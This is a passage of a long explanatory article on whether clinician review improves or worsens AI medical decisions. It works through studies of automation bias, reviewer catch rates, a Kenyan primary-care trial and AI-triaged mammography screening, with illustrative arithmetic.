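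The clinical evidence is milder. Peng Liu and colleagues found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, juniors' more than seniors', but that clinician-AI teams rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Medical Economics quotes a JAMA article that cites the same review as finding that teams did not outperform AI alone. This does not mean that the teams did worse than the AI. If having a clinician check the AI leaves accuracy unchanged, the check takes only time and money, which a clinic might gladly spend for other reasons, but if it lowers accuracy, it also harms patients.

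Few studies of LLMs are available to pool. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies. In the two that reported combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, clinicians with an LLM scored an average of 4.88 points higher than clinicians without one. But the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would likely fall, ran from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of about 41. In studies that also tested the LLM alone, clinicians with an LLM did not consistently outperform it.

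*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a broader 2026 review of 140 studies, is more favourable to collaboration and reports that most studies found benefits when clinicians and AI worked together. It also reports that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently, so a "benefit" may mean only that the team did better than a clinician without AI.

The studies therefore support a narrower claim than the JAMA article's. When an AI is more accurate than the human who makes the final decision after seeing its complete answer, the human usually doesn't improve on the AI's accuracy and sometimes reduces it. Most advisory AI is used this way today, but people and AI can work together in other ways.

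### How a pair can beat both its members

A pair can do better than its stronger member only if the weaker one is sometimes right when the stronger one is wrong. Suppose an AI and a clinician each diagnose the same 100 cases, with these invented results:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 70 | 17 |
| AI wrong | 5 | 8 |

The AI gets 87 cases right and the clinician gets 75. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 92, because the clinician is right on five cases that the AI misses. If the clinician were never right when the AI was wrong, that person would get 87, the same as the AI alone.

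The hard part is choosing correctly in the 22 cases where exactly one of the two is right, the AI in 17 and the clinician in five. Choosing by coin toss would give 81 correct answers overall, halfway between the AI's score and the clinician's. For the pair to beat the AI alone, the clinician has to correct more of the AI's errors in those five cases than they overturn of its right answers in the 17. A clinician who corrects four can overturn at most three. The JAMA paper correctly argues that this gets harder as AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn.

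Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface and pool of participants for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and people with the AI were 69% accurate, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate and people with the AI were 90% accurate, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, but they did not test this. If this holds in clinics, a specialist might improve on an AI's accuracy, while a tired generalist using the same AI would do worse than the AI alone.

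The strongest evidence for mixed groups in medicine comes from a study that avoided this problem because no one had to choose. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) took 40,762 sets of diagnoses that physicians had made on 2,133 vignettes and had five LLMs diagnose the same cases. A formula then combined the answers, giving each diagnosis more points the higher it stood on a list and weighting those points according to the source's accuracy on other cases.

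In the case of the woman with the swollen calf, suppose the LLM has a weight of 1.5 and lists infection first and a clot second. The physician has a weight of 1 and lists a clot first and a torn muscle second. A diagnosis earns the full weight for a first place and half of it for a second. Infection gets 1.5 points, a torn muscle 0.5, and a clot 0.75 + 1 = 1.75. The clot ranks first overall, even though the LLM, the more accurate of the two, put it second.

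Groups that mixed physicians and LLMs were more accurate than physicians alone or LLMs alone. The five LLMs together outperformed 85% of the physicians, yet adding even one physician improved the result, because physicians and LLMs made different mistakes. Depending on the model, an LLM left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34–54% of cases, and an individual physician named it in 30–38% of those cases.

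These LLMs date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones presumably miss fewer diagnoses. It is unknown whether physicians would still catch a third of the diagnoses that newer ones miss, since the hardest cases for an AI may also be the hardest for people. The method also saves no labour, because a physician has to work through every case.

The physicians here gave their judgement without seeing the AI's opinion, and they had no control over the final decision, which the formula determined. The result therefore supports getting an independent human opinion, but not letting that human overrule the AI, which is what most hospitals mean by review. A clinic that could not afford a second opinion on every case might collect independent opinions on some cases and send only the disagreements to a senior doctor, though none of these studies tested that arrangement.

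### What written cases leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes, which can bias the comparison either way. Some features favour the AI. The facts are already gathered and organised, and, as Everett and colleagues point out, an LLM has usually trained on text that includes structured cases like these. Brodeur and colleagues' emergency department comparison used real hospital records but was still limited to text, so nobody could see how distressed a patient was.

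Other features of vignette studies put the pair at a disadvantage. The doctor and the AI receive identical facts, which removes one of the main reasons their errors might differ. In a clinic, the doctor may notice that the woman with the swollen calf is short of breath, or remember that she always plays down her symptoms. If the AI knows neither, the doctor has a good reason to overrule it that a vignette would not have supplied.

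This advantage may not last. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) criticizes the JAMA article but agrees that AI will learn to turn a confusing real case into an accurate summary. Wachter disagrees with the article about how much physicians offer beyond diagnosis and choosing treatments, and how much patients will keep valuing it. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues that whether better answers on simulated cases lead to better health is a separate question.

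Vignettes also give clinicians more time than many would have at work. Participants in Everett and colleagues' trial spent more than ten minutes on each case and knew that researchers would grade their answers. A doctor who signs AI-drafted prescriptions in bulk has no time to form an independent opinion, so the doctor and the AI together can hardly do better than the AI alone.

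## Work out how many errors a human check would remove

Three numbers determine whether a doctor's check leaves fewer errors than the AI would make alone. The error rate, e, is the share of cases the AI gets wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those errors that the doctor corrects. The wrong-override rate, o, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the doctor changes to incorrect ones.

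The errors left after review are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

errors left = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

Without review, the AI's error rate would be e. Review therefore helps only if the share of errors the reviewer removes, ec, is greater than the share they add, (1 − e)o.

Suppose physicians review 1,000 prescription renewals written by an AI. They catch 40% of its errors and wrongly change 3% of its correct renewals.

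| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI's errors | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the physicians catch | 40 | 8 |
| Errors they miss | 60 | 12 |
| Correct renewals they wrongly change | 27 | 29 |
| Errors after review | 87 (8.7%) | 41 (4.1%) |

The same physicians remove about an eighth of the first AI's errors but double the number made by the second. At these rates of catching and introducing errors, review adds more errors than it removes when the AI is wrong in fewer than about 7% of cases. The physicians could improve on the second AI without catching more of its errors only if they wrongly changed fewer than one in 120 of its correct renewals.

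This is the arithmetic behind the JAMA article's claim that review will do more harm as AI improves. But the arithmetic depends on reviewers behaving the same way with a good AI as with a poor one. A reviewer who learns that an AI is nearly always right will probably overrule it less often, which helps, but may also search less carefully for its errors.

### Weigh the errors by the harm they do

Counting errors treats them all as equally serious. With the second AI, the physicians prevent 8 errors and introduce about 29, so review is still worthwhile if a prevented error would have done at least 3.7 times as much harm as an introduced one.

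That seems plausible for a blood pressure tablet. A physician who wrongly refuses a renewal usually causes a phone call and a day's delay, while one who catches a dangerous combination of drugs may prevent a hospital admission. It is less clear for an anticoagulant, because a patient who wrongly goes without it could have a stroke. A clinic should therefore estimate the ratio separately for each type of decision.

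Review prevents less harm after the AI has acted, and may no longer be worthwhile even if it would have been beforehand. Suppose that half of the errors the physicians catch have already harmed the patient. Catching 40% of errors then prevents only as much harm as catching 20% before the AI acts. With the first AI, 80 harmful errors would remain and the physicians would add 27, for a total of 107, which is worse than having no review.

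### Automation bias

Estimating the catch rate from how well clinicians do the task unaided usually gives too high a figure, because of automation bias. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) describe two forms of this bias in *Stuck on Suggestions*. In a commission error, a person adopts a wrong output without checking it, as when a radiologist calls a harmless shadow suspicious because the AI did. In an omission error, a person misses something because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour in an image that the AI left unmarked.

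Researchers usually study automation bias by planting errors in the AI's output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

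Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results give a catch rate and a wrong-override rate for each group. Putting those rates into the formula gives the errors left when the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, as it was here.

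| Radiologists | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29% |

Even with an AI this poor, only the very experienced radiologists would have reduced the share of wrong ratings, and only by about one percentage point. But a wrong rating is not always a clinical mistake. For example, "negative" and "benign" are separate categories on the scale, and a woman with either rating returns for her next routine screening.

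The experiment has other limits. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists' readings did not affect patients. Diagnostic Imaging adds that the researchers did not test radiologists without AI, so radiologists may often have rated some of the 12 mammograms wrongly even without it. The results are good evidence that wrong advice misleads radiologists at every level of experience, but not of how often this happens in a screening clinic.

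Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time with the AI. A hospital that relied on the unaided figure would expect its readers to find seven in ten of the cancers that the AI missed, when they might find four. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

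When an AI sorts cases and clinicians review only the ones it flags, they catch none of the cases it wrongly clears, however good they are.

### Planted errors in written advice

An LLM's advice could be more persuasive than a rating because it comes with fluent reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

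*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, it must have been right about 62% of the time on the three flawed ones.

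That is a much higher catch rate than the radiologists achieved. One reason may be that the physicians did not have to look at the advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, and the rest could not have been misled by it. A clinician who has to approve an AI's output cannot ignore it in this way.

### A catch rate from intensive care

Reviewers did far better in a simulated intensive care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 physicians using a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an actor playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommended doses and said whether they would stop the AI from giving them automatically. The researchers had made the recommended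 doses unsafe for two of the six patients.

The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe dose recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones. If every stopped safe recommendation counted as an error, review would reduce errors only if more than about 26% of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, the physicians would stop about eight of them, along with nearly 290 safe ones.

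This overstates the harm done by review, because nobody knows the best dose for each patient with sepsis, and a physician who rejected a safe recommendation may have replaced it with another safe dose. It may also overstate the benefit, because Festor and colleagues defined unsafe doses as extreme ones, which are easier to spot than a dose that is somewhat too high. The physicians also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively, which gave them a reason to be suspicious.

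Asking a colleague can reduce the harm from both kinds of mistake. When Festor and colleagues also counted requests for a senior opinion, the share of unsafe recommendations stopped or referred rose to 92%. Junior physicians asked much more often than senior ones (70% against 28%) and, with these requests counted, let through no more unsafe recommendations. If a reviewer doubts a correct recommendation and refers the case instead of changing the treatment, the decision takes longer but the patient may still get the right treatment.

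Eye-tracking glasses gave useful data for half of the physicians. These physicians looked more at the AI's screen when its recommendation was unsafe, but they did not go back to the chart or monitor. They seem to have relied on their earlier assessment of the patient. A reviewer who starts from the AI's recommendation would have no assessment of their own to compare it with.

### Which remedies reduce over-reliance

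**Training.** In the trial in Pakistan, bad advice still misled physicians after a 20-hour course. Every participant had taken the course, so, as Sánchez notes, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to classify tissue images as diseased or healthy by whether dark or light cells predominated. An AI advised them and repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. In the first of three experiments, with 175 university students, those told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad advice less than those told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about AI errors also helped in the second experiment.

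But in the third experiment, people who received the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without AI. The disease was invented and the task was easy without AI, so the result is weak evidence about diagnoses that doctors find hard. Still, it suggests that a clinic should not rely on a warning label to protect patients from an AI with a known flaw.

An explanation should help if it gives the reviewer something to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or with step-by-step reasoning.

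Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, while the other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists adopted its diagnosis about 30% of the time if they saw this reasoning, but 63–80% of the time if the wrong diagnosis headed a list of five. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list may look complete and discourage people from considering other diagnoses.

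Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a plain answer and 65% for the first diagnosis when it gave a list. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases in which all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. This comparison left out many of the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference, so the explanation itself may still have helped.

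The results also show that rejecting a wrong answer does not always lead to the right one. With step-by-step reasoning, the radiologists rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses and kept more than 90% of its right ones. If they had corrected every wrong diagnosis they rejected, they would have been at least 86% accurate. But they were less accurate than GPT-4 alone, which was right 80% of the time. They must often have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, so their true catch rate was probably below 40%.

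Explanations that highlight parts of an image have done less well. In a randomised trial from 2022–23, 457 US hospital clinicians judged the causes of acute respiratory failure in vignettes that included chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73% without AI, and a systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding image-based explanations reduced the loss to 9.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding highlighted images did not improve it significantly further.

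A highlighted patch shows the clinician where the software found its evidence, but not why that evidence points to pneumonia rather than heart failure. Written reasoning contains claims that a radiologist can check against the scan. This difference may explain the different results, although the trials also differed in participants, tasks and AI systems. However, an LLM's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

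A clinician who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's output has something to compare it with. The physicians in the intensive care simulation all worked this way, so we can't tell how much it contributed to their high catch rate. Everett and colleagues compared judging before seeing the AI's output with judging after, and found no significant difference in overall scores, but they did not plant errors.

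Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer does not fully protect clinicians from its errors. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but they replaced a correct estimate with the AI's wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Recording an opinion first still helps a clinic see which answers the AI changed and in which direction.

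**Behavioural nudges.** The most promising result comes from a second trial by the Pakistani group. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their expectations, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

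The ratings were averages from three other LLMs, so the physicians received new information as well as a prompt to be careful. Much of the benefit may have come from those LLMs catching errors in another AI's output. The researchers had inserted those errors by hand, and they may be easier for other models to detect than natural errors, which different LLMs may share. If the method also works on natural errors, a clinic could use disagreement between models to choose the cases that most need human review. This would suit an autonomous AI as well as an advisory one, since cases on which the models agreed could go ahead without review.

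### What a reviewer can check in the time available

A doctor who signs fifty prescriptions in ten minutes has 12 seconds for each. That is long enough to notice a drug the patient has never taken or a dose ten times too high, but too short to open the laboratory results and see that the patient's kidneys are failing. The doctor may therefore catch a reasonable share of the errors visible on the screen and almost none of the rest.

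Festor and colleagues gave physicians about seven minutes per patient and put them under no time pressure. At that pace, fifty cases would take nearly six hours. Clinics would not spend that long on routine renewals, so they should not expect the people who sign them to catch 83% of errors.

In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the pathology experts relied on the AI more under time pressure. They did not abandon correct estimates more often, but their errors were larger when they did. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. Those are often the cases for which a clinic most wants a human check.

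Checking can also use up the time the AI was supposed to save. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply to a patient. Twenty more seconds of checking per reply would cancel the saving. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study in which errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts gave physicians more editing to do.

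Some human checks remove enough errors to justify the time they take. According to *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition by nearly nine in ten, from 63.6% to 7.8%. The software made many errors, and a clinician correcting a note can usually remember the conversation it describes. Omissions are harder to spot than mistakes in the text. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

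As the AI improves, reviewers have to do more work to catch each error. Suppose a check takes 4.5 minutes and catches 40% of errors. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, reviewers catch one error in every 25 cases, which takes just under two hours. If it is wrong in 2%, they have to check 125 cases to catch one, which takes more than nine hours. That may be worthwhile if the error would have killed someone, but clinicians could also spend those nine hours on about forty ordinary 14-minute appointments.

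Rare errors are also easier to miss. Psychologists have found that people searching images overlook a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, partly because they stop expecting any and end the search sooner. A physician who has approved 400 correct renewals in a row likewise has little reason to expect an error in the next one. Fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads make errors even easier to miss.

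Catch rates from planted-error experiments are hard to apply to a clinic, because the AI in those experiments was wrong in 30–50% of cases. Participants who notice several errors may become more vigilant than they would be at work, which would make the measured catch rate too high. But no patient was at risk, so they may instead have been less careful than usual. A clinic can get a more relevant figure by adding a few known errors to its reviewers' normal queue, with a safeguard that stops those errors from reaching patients. Occasional planted errors may also help reviewers stay alert, as they do for airport baggage screeners.

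### Advice compared with sign-off

A clinician who receives advice still has to make a decision, and has usually examined the patient or read the record to do so. With sign-off, the AI has already written the prescription, letter or note, and the clinician only has to approve it. An inattentive clinician who signs therefore lets the AI's errors through, whereas one who ignores advice relies on their own judgement.

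Physician sign-off worked badly in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. Even so, 90% of the physicians thought the drafts were trustworthy and 75% thought they were safe to use.

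With a catch rate of one in three, the physicians would reduce total errors from an AI that was wrong in 2% of cases only if they introduced errors into fewer than about one in 150 of its correct drafts. The simulation did not measure how often they did this. Editing a good draft is less likely to introduce an error than choosing a different diagnosis, so review could still have been useful overall. But two-thirds of the AI's errors would have reached patients under a physician's name.

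Other results are more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI-drafted notes described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false statement, and the least experienced one left it in. One invented procedure is too little evidence to estimate a catch rate, but physicians can check this sort of error against the record.

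There is also some evidence from real consultations that doctors do not simply copy advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. However, this does not show whether the physicians noticed when the chatbot was wrong, since adopting a few errors would hardly change their notes overall.

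There is even less evidence on sign-off in everyday practice. *From authoring to editing*, an article on training doctors to use AI-written notes, points out that studies have mostly measured time saved and workload. They have not established that the clinicians who sign the notes read them, let alone catch the errors. The catch rate may be close to zero in extreme cases, such as some insurers' rapid sign-offs of refusals.

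## Compare patient outcomes with the care otherwise available

A human check can remove errors without making patients any healthier, because some errors do no harm and many illnesses clear up by themselves. Anyone who hands a clinical decision to an AI therefore needs evidence of how patients fare afterwards and what care they would get otherwise. Patients facing a three-month wait for a doctor may be much better off with an AI, even if it is slightly worse than the doctor.

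### Why better decisions may not mean healthier patients

Hospitals have often improved what they could measure without helping patients, a history Ranji draws on in his reply to the JAMA article. Researchers who study the quality of care distinguish structures (such as staff and equipment), processes (what clinicians do) and outcomes (what happens to patients). Some processes are strongly linked to outcomes, but hospitals have adopted others on weak evidence. Ranji argues that research on AI risks repeating this mistake because much of it measures processes, such as choosing a test or following a guideline.

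Correcting a diagnosis helps a patient recover only if it changes the treatment, the patient takes the new treatment, and the patient would not have recovered without it. Suppose an AI corrects 50 wrong diagnoses among 1,000 patients. In 30 of those cases the treatment stays the same, because the mistaken and correct diagnoses both call for rest and fluids. Of the other 20 patients, five never take the new treatment and ten would have recovered without it, so only five are better off. A study that compared recoveries would therefore have a difference of five patients in 1,000 to detect, rather than the 50 it would have if it compared diagnoses.

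Testing an AI on real patients does not close this gap unless researchers also track how those patients fare. In a response that Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite Zeltzer's study of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient by online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patients and had access to the AI's recommendations, but their own were still worse. This is a good answer to critics who think AI outperforms physicians only on tidy written cases, but it doesn't answer Ranji, because the study compared recommendations rather than how patients recovered.

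### A trial of AI advice in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether LLM advice improves patients' health, carried out in 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. It studied clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care because doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD's mostly rich countries.

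OpenAI's GPT-4o read each patient's record as the officer filled it in, then showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions about diagnosis and treatment. The officer could accept, change or ignore the suggestions.

The researchers randomly assigned officers, not patients, to work with or without the AI, because an officer could not easily switch between the two from one patient to the next. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 officers between April and July 2025. Callers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit without knowing which of them had received AI-assisted care. A panel of family physicians then decided which cases were treatment failures. A failure could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a death.

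Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and in 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). In the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, the result is compatible with no effect.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

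Outcomes look slightly better without AI in the raw percentages but better with AI in the adjusted ratio, probably because the two groups of patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients arrive sicker, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics, not just the effect of AI.

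Two invented clinics show how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where failure is common | 16 of 400 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Clinic where failure is rare | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics together | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

In each clinic, failures are a quarter less common with AI. The combined figures make the AI look harmful only because most patients treated with AI went to the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

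The adjusted result is therefore the better guide. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that there were five fewer failures per 1,000 patients overall, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a reduction of a quarter. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one, so Ranji goes a little too far in citing it as a case in which the process improved and the outcome did not.

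### Better notes, similar treatment

The documented care did improve. Experts rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 70% higher with AI. But the software let officers copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be only in the wording.

The officers' actions changed less than their notes. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in whether feverish patients received the right antibiotic treatment, or in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure or began treating it. These comparisons involved fewer patients, and some were very imprecise. Still, if the notes improved more than the prescriptions did, there was little reason to expect patients to recover faster.

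Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, gives another explanation in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Much of primary care deals with conditions that get better by themselves, so improved reasoning may barely change patient outcomes. Deaths and hospital admissions matter more, but they are so rare in these clinics that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms, although reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the AI.

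The clinics also had regular audits and peer review before the trial, so they had less room to improve than poorly run clinics would. And GPT-4o is now well behind the best models.

### What officers did with serious warnings

A red signal meant that the AI had classified something in the record as wrong or dangerous. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. They rated 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and were neutral about the rest. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

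The experts judged the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%). At most 82 of these responses can have come from trusting bad advice, because the experts rated all but 82 of the recommendations as safe. At least 634 of the unjustified responses were therefore to recommendations rated as safe.

This somewhat supports the view that clinicians fail to use much of what an accurate AI offers. It does not show that patients would have done better with the AI in control, because no group of patients had their care decided by AI alone. GPT-4o also worked from what an officer had asked, observed and typed, whereas an autonomous system would have to gather that information itself. The experts reviewed only red alerts, so their review did not cover errors the AI marked green.

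The experts also judged from records, which may have left out an officer's reason for holding back, such as a patient being unable to pay for a test. An autonomous AI that acted on every red alert would have ignored such reasons and carried out the unsafe 4.2% as well. Agweyu and colleagues did not introduce any incentive or rule to make officers act on the alerts. A clinic could try that before considering whether to remove the officer's control, perhaps by asking for a written reason when an officer dismisses a red alert.

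### One radiologist instead of two

Breast screening offers better evidence about reducing human review. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to a system in which an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

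The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. They tend to be more aggressive, so their number is a better indicator of women's health than the number of cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results.

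| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a 12% reduction that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to test whether the AI system was no more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that limit.

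The gain in sensitivity is more convincing but harder to interpret. Screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, calculated from the percentages. Radiologists with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Most of the additional cancers would apparently not have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have caused harm later, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have harmed the woman, who is then treated unnecessarily. Only longer follow-up can show how many there are of each.

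In MASAI, the AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, however one interprets the extra cancers. But a radiologist still read every image, so the study is good evidence for dropping the second reader in most cases and only indirect evidence about dropping both readers. According to AJMC (2026), the researchers say the study does not support replacing health professionals.

### When the AI clears images alone

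A Spanish trial came closer to testing autonomy. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how Elías-Cabot and colleagues had an AI score images from 31,301 women on a scale of 1 to 10. The AI alone classified images scoring 7 or below as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The researchers compared this with ordinary reading, in which two radiologists read the same images without AI.

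| | Two radiologists without AI | AI clears low scores, radiologists read the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women called back for tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI cleared 19,917 women by itself, nearly two-thirds of the total. These clearances saved the labour, but they cannot account for the extra cancers detected. All 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found were in images that radiologists read with AI advice. The ordinary readers found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, including 11 in women the AI had cleared, or about one in every 1,800 women cleared.

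The AI strategy would also call back about 190 more women without cancer. The rise in recalls was too large to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

Two radiologists also read every woman's images without AI, so nobody depended on the AI's all-clear. The 11 missed cancers are a minimum because they include only those noticed by the radiologists reading without AI. The researchers also could not use interval cancers to compare the strategies, because every woman had received both. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the results demonstrate the "feasibility" of partly automated screening.

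Norwegian records suggest that such a system might miss few cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested an AI on past images. If the AI had cleared the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores, it would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found, or about one for every 6,700 women cleared. It would also have cleared 625 of the 1,812 women who later developed interval cancers. Radiologists had cleared those women too, so the AI would have done no worse for them, but a low score does not guarantee that a woman won't be diagnosed with cancer before her next screening.

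Missing even a few cancers to save labour may not be worthwhile for a screening service with plenty of radiologists, but a service where women wait months for a reading might save more lives by using the labour saved to shorten the wait. No trial has yet followed women cleared by AI alone to see how many cancers appeared later.

### Insulin advice without waiting for an appointment

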